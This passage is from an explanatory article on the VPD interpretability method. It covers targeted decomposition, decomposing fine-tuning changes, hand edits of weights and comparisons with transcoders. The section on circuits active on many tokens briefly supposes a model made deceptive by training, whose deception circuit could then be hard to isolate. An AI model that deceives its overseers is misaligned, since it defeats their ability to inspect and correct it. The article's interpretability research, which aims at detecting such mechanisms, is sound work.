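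The developers' next paper also fits the cautious view better. In July 2026, Lee Sharkey, who managed the VPD project, and Antoine Vigouroux published *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They call scaling parameter decomposition to large models "a costly and risky endeavor" and note that there would be no known answers to guide the engineering. The forum post is best read as a claim that larger experiments are worth starting. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full VPD decomposition of a larger model.

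### Circuits that are active on many tokens

The commenter who worried about frequently active circuits was thinking of cases like a circuit for a deceptive character who tries not to get caught. This circuit might matter on one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, which is rare enough for VPD. If later training made the model itself deceptive, the same circuit could be active much more often.

Bushnaq replied that VPD should in theory separate two circuits that are both active on most tokens, because separating them lowers the training loss. He didn't know whether the current method could do this in practice.

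A simple calculation supports both parts of the reply. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one circuits that share no direction, and each is necessary at a fraction $p$ of positions, independently of the other. If VPD separates them, the average number of important subcomponents is $2p$. If it finds two mixtures of them instead, both mixtures are necessary whenever either circuit is, so the average is $2(2p - p^2)$. Separating the circuits reduces the total by

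$$1 - \frac{2p}{2(2p - p^2)} = \frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

| How often each circuit is necessary | Reduction from separating them |
|---|---|
| 1% of positions | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |
| Always | 0% |

The incentive to separate two circuits shrinks steadily as they are needed more often, and disappears only when both are always needed. If each is needed 99% of the time, though, an optimiser would have to detect a 1% difference in a noisy loss. Circuits that tend to be active together would be even harder to separate.

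Transcoders face a similar difficulty because they are also trained to have few active latents. The objection is a reason for caution about both methods and doesn't favour either. It would matter more if the mechanisms behind deception or long-term planning were active almost constantly, and no experiment with either method has settled whether they are.

### Decomposing only part of a model's behaviour

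Researchers who want to know how a model handles one kind of text may not need all its mechanisms. The simplest approach is to train the decomposition only on that text, as Christensen and Smith did with two sentences. But two sentences produce only a narrow range of activations, and the training loss does not constrain a subcomponent's read direction outside that range. Deleting the subcomponent may therefore have unpredictable effects on other text.

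Vigouroux and Sharkey prevent this by training on two streams of text. On the target text, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's output while an adversary ablates the remainders. On ordinary text, the remainders stay at full strength, so they can contain every mechanism that isn't used on the target text. The importance penalty covers both streams, so a subcomponent that is also necessary on ordinary text raises the loss. VPD therefore moves whatever isn't needed for the target text into the remainders.

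In a test on the compressed-computation model, targeting three of the 100 inputs recovered three mechanisms. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500, and five available subcomponents per matrix were enough instead of at least 100.

They then applied the method to VPD's four-layer language model, with CSS code (which sets the appearance of web pages) as the target. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition, or, by the estimate above, less than a third of the compute used to train the model. The method found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, this model mostly predicted "the".

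This shows that the subcomponents are enough for a rough imitation of the model on CSS, but many are also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't erase the model's knowledge of CSS by deleting them all. Some subcomponents were more specific. One is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and deleting it damaged predictions on CSS while barely affecting other languages.

Narrowing the target text can reduce compute only so far, because every training step still runs the whole target model. Targeting also requires researchers to know which text to examine. If an unknown behaviour appears only in unusual situations, the chosen text may contain no example of it, and its mechanisms would then stay in the remainder. When mechanisms are redundant, the method may also find one and miss its backup.

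A second proposal, from Bushnaq and colleagues, is to decompose only what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning turns a matrix $W$ into $W + D$, researchers would leave $W$ intact and divide only the change:

$$W + D = W + \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Removing all the pieces from the fine-tuned model would restore the original. If fine-tuning added a rank-4 matrix to each weight matrix, as few as four pieces per matrix could account for the whole change. Studying these pieces could help explain what safety training or a suspicious dataset did to a model. It wouldn't fully explain the resulting behaviour, because fine-tuning may mostly strengthen or redirect mechanisms that already exist in $W$. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest expressing each training update in terms of existing subcomponents, to see what the update teaches the model. Both ideas are still proposals.

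### Editing a model by hand

If a subcomponent is a real part of a model's computation, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent in the third MLP layer that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They rewrote its output to make the model complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o".

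Let $v$ be the direction the subcomponent reads and $w_o$ the vector that the model uses to score the token "o". In outline, the edit is

$$W'x = Wx - \alpha k\, w_o\,(v \cdot x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $k$ adjusts for the lengths of the vectors. On emoticons, $v \cdot x$ is negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the score of "o" rises.

They compared the edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning technique that learns a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. They trained LoRAs on the same matrix with 10 or 947 examples, rewarding "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalising changes to the other tokens in the example. They then measured how much probability each version gave to "o" and how far its other predictions differed from the original model's:

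| Fine-tune compared with the edit | Side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Side effects across the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | LoRA better | Edit better |
| LoRA with 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The edit works, but ordinary fine-tuning works better when there are enough examples. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and the example "cherry picked", because they chose a behaviour that a few subcomponents seemed to handle almost exclusively. They think the method is more promising when labelled examples are scarce or people need to understand the edit. They used the first editing technique they tried, which doesn't account for how the model's last layer will respond to the new output.

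The results of the hackathon project on German text are more favourable to VPD. Its author fine-tuned a single number, the strength of one subcomponent, to destroy the model's ability to predict German. About four German tokens were enough to do this with little damage to English, while LoRAs needed 32. The model's ability to predict French and Spanish was also largely preserved, but its ability to predict Italian wasn't. The author acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because VPD had already used a great deal of German text to find the subcomponent.

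Vigouroux and Sharkey made a stricter test on the 12-layer model, which completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They selected two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They then swapped the write directions within each pair:

$$u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top \;\longrightarrow\; r\,u_2 v_1^\top + \tfrac{1}{r}\,u_1 v_2^\top$$

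The factor $r$ corrects for the different strengths at which the two subcomponents activate. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the subcomponents carry the two associations, because the decomposition wasn't trained to allow such swaps and, according to the paper, these were the only two pairs tried. But the associations are short, memorised sequences, and removing a broad area of knowledge, such as biology, would be much harder.

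### Editing weights and steering with latents

With transcoders, researchers usually change a model's behaviour by steering, which means altering activations while the model runs. To increase a latent's activation $a$ by a factor of $s$, they add $(s-1)\,a\,d$ to the activations, where $d$ is the latent's decoder vector.

A VPD edit changes the weights permanently, so the edited model needs no extra software. Steering is easy to reverse and can apply to one prompt or one token position, but scaling a latent wherever it occurs requires running its encoder alongside the model. Steering is therefore convenient for testing an explanation, while a weight edit is more convenient for changing a model that other people will use.

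Latents have an advantage for precise changes because their activations are exactly zero below a threshold, so scaling one does nothing on most text. A subcomponent has no threshold, so if $v \cdot x$ is −4 on emoticons and 0.2 on some unrelated word, the edit above raises the score of "o" on the emoticon and slightly lowers it on the other word. VPD's importance predictor may assign the subcomponent low importance on that word, but the edit still applies because the predictor isn't part of the edited model.

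The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Cao and colleagues, who edited weights with both kinds of part. They picked a latent of a separate SAE at a matrix's output, found the parts that affected it most, and subtracted those parts from the matrix. They then divided the change in the chosen latent by the change in the others, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random parts. A score of 1 is no better than random:

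| Parts removed | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD's parts were no more useful than random ones on any of the models. Poor settings may explain this on Gemma and Qwen, where the parts were barely interpretable, but are a less convincing explanation on GPT-2, where the parts scored clearly above chance in the intruder test. However, the measure favours the other two methods, because they learn to reproduce the matrix's output, which is where the SAE is. VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions, and the edits to emoticons, German and numpy all succeeded when judged by those predictions. A fairer test of the two methods would compare the emoticon edit with scaling a transcoder latent on the four-layer model, using the same measures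 of side effects.
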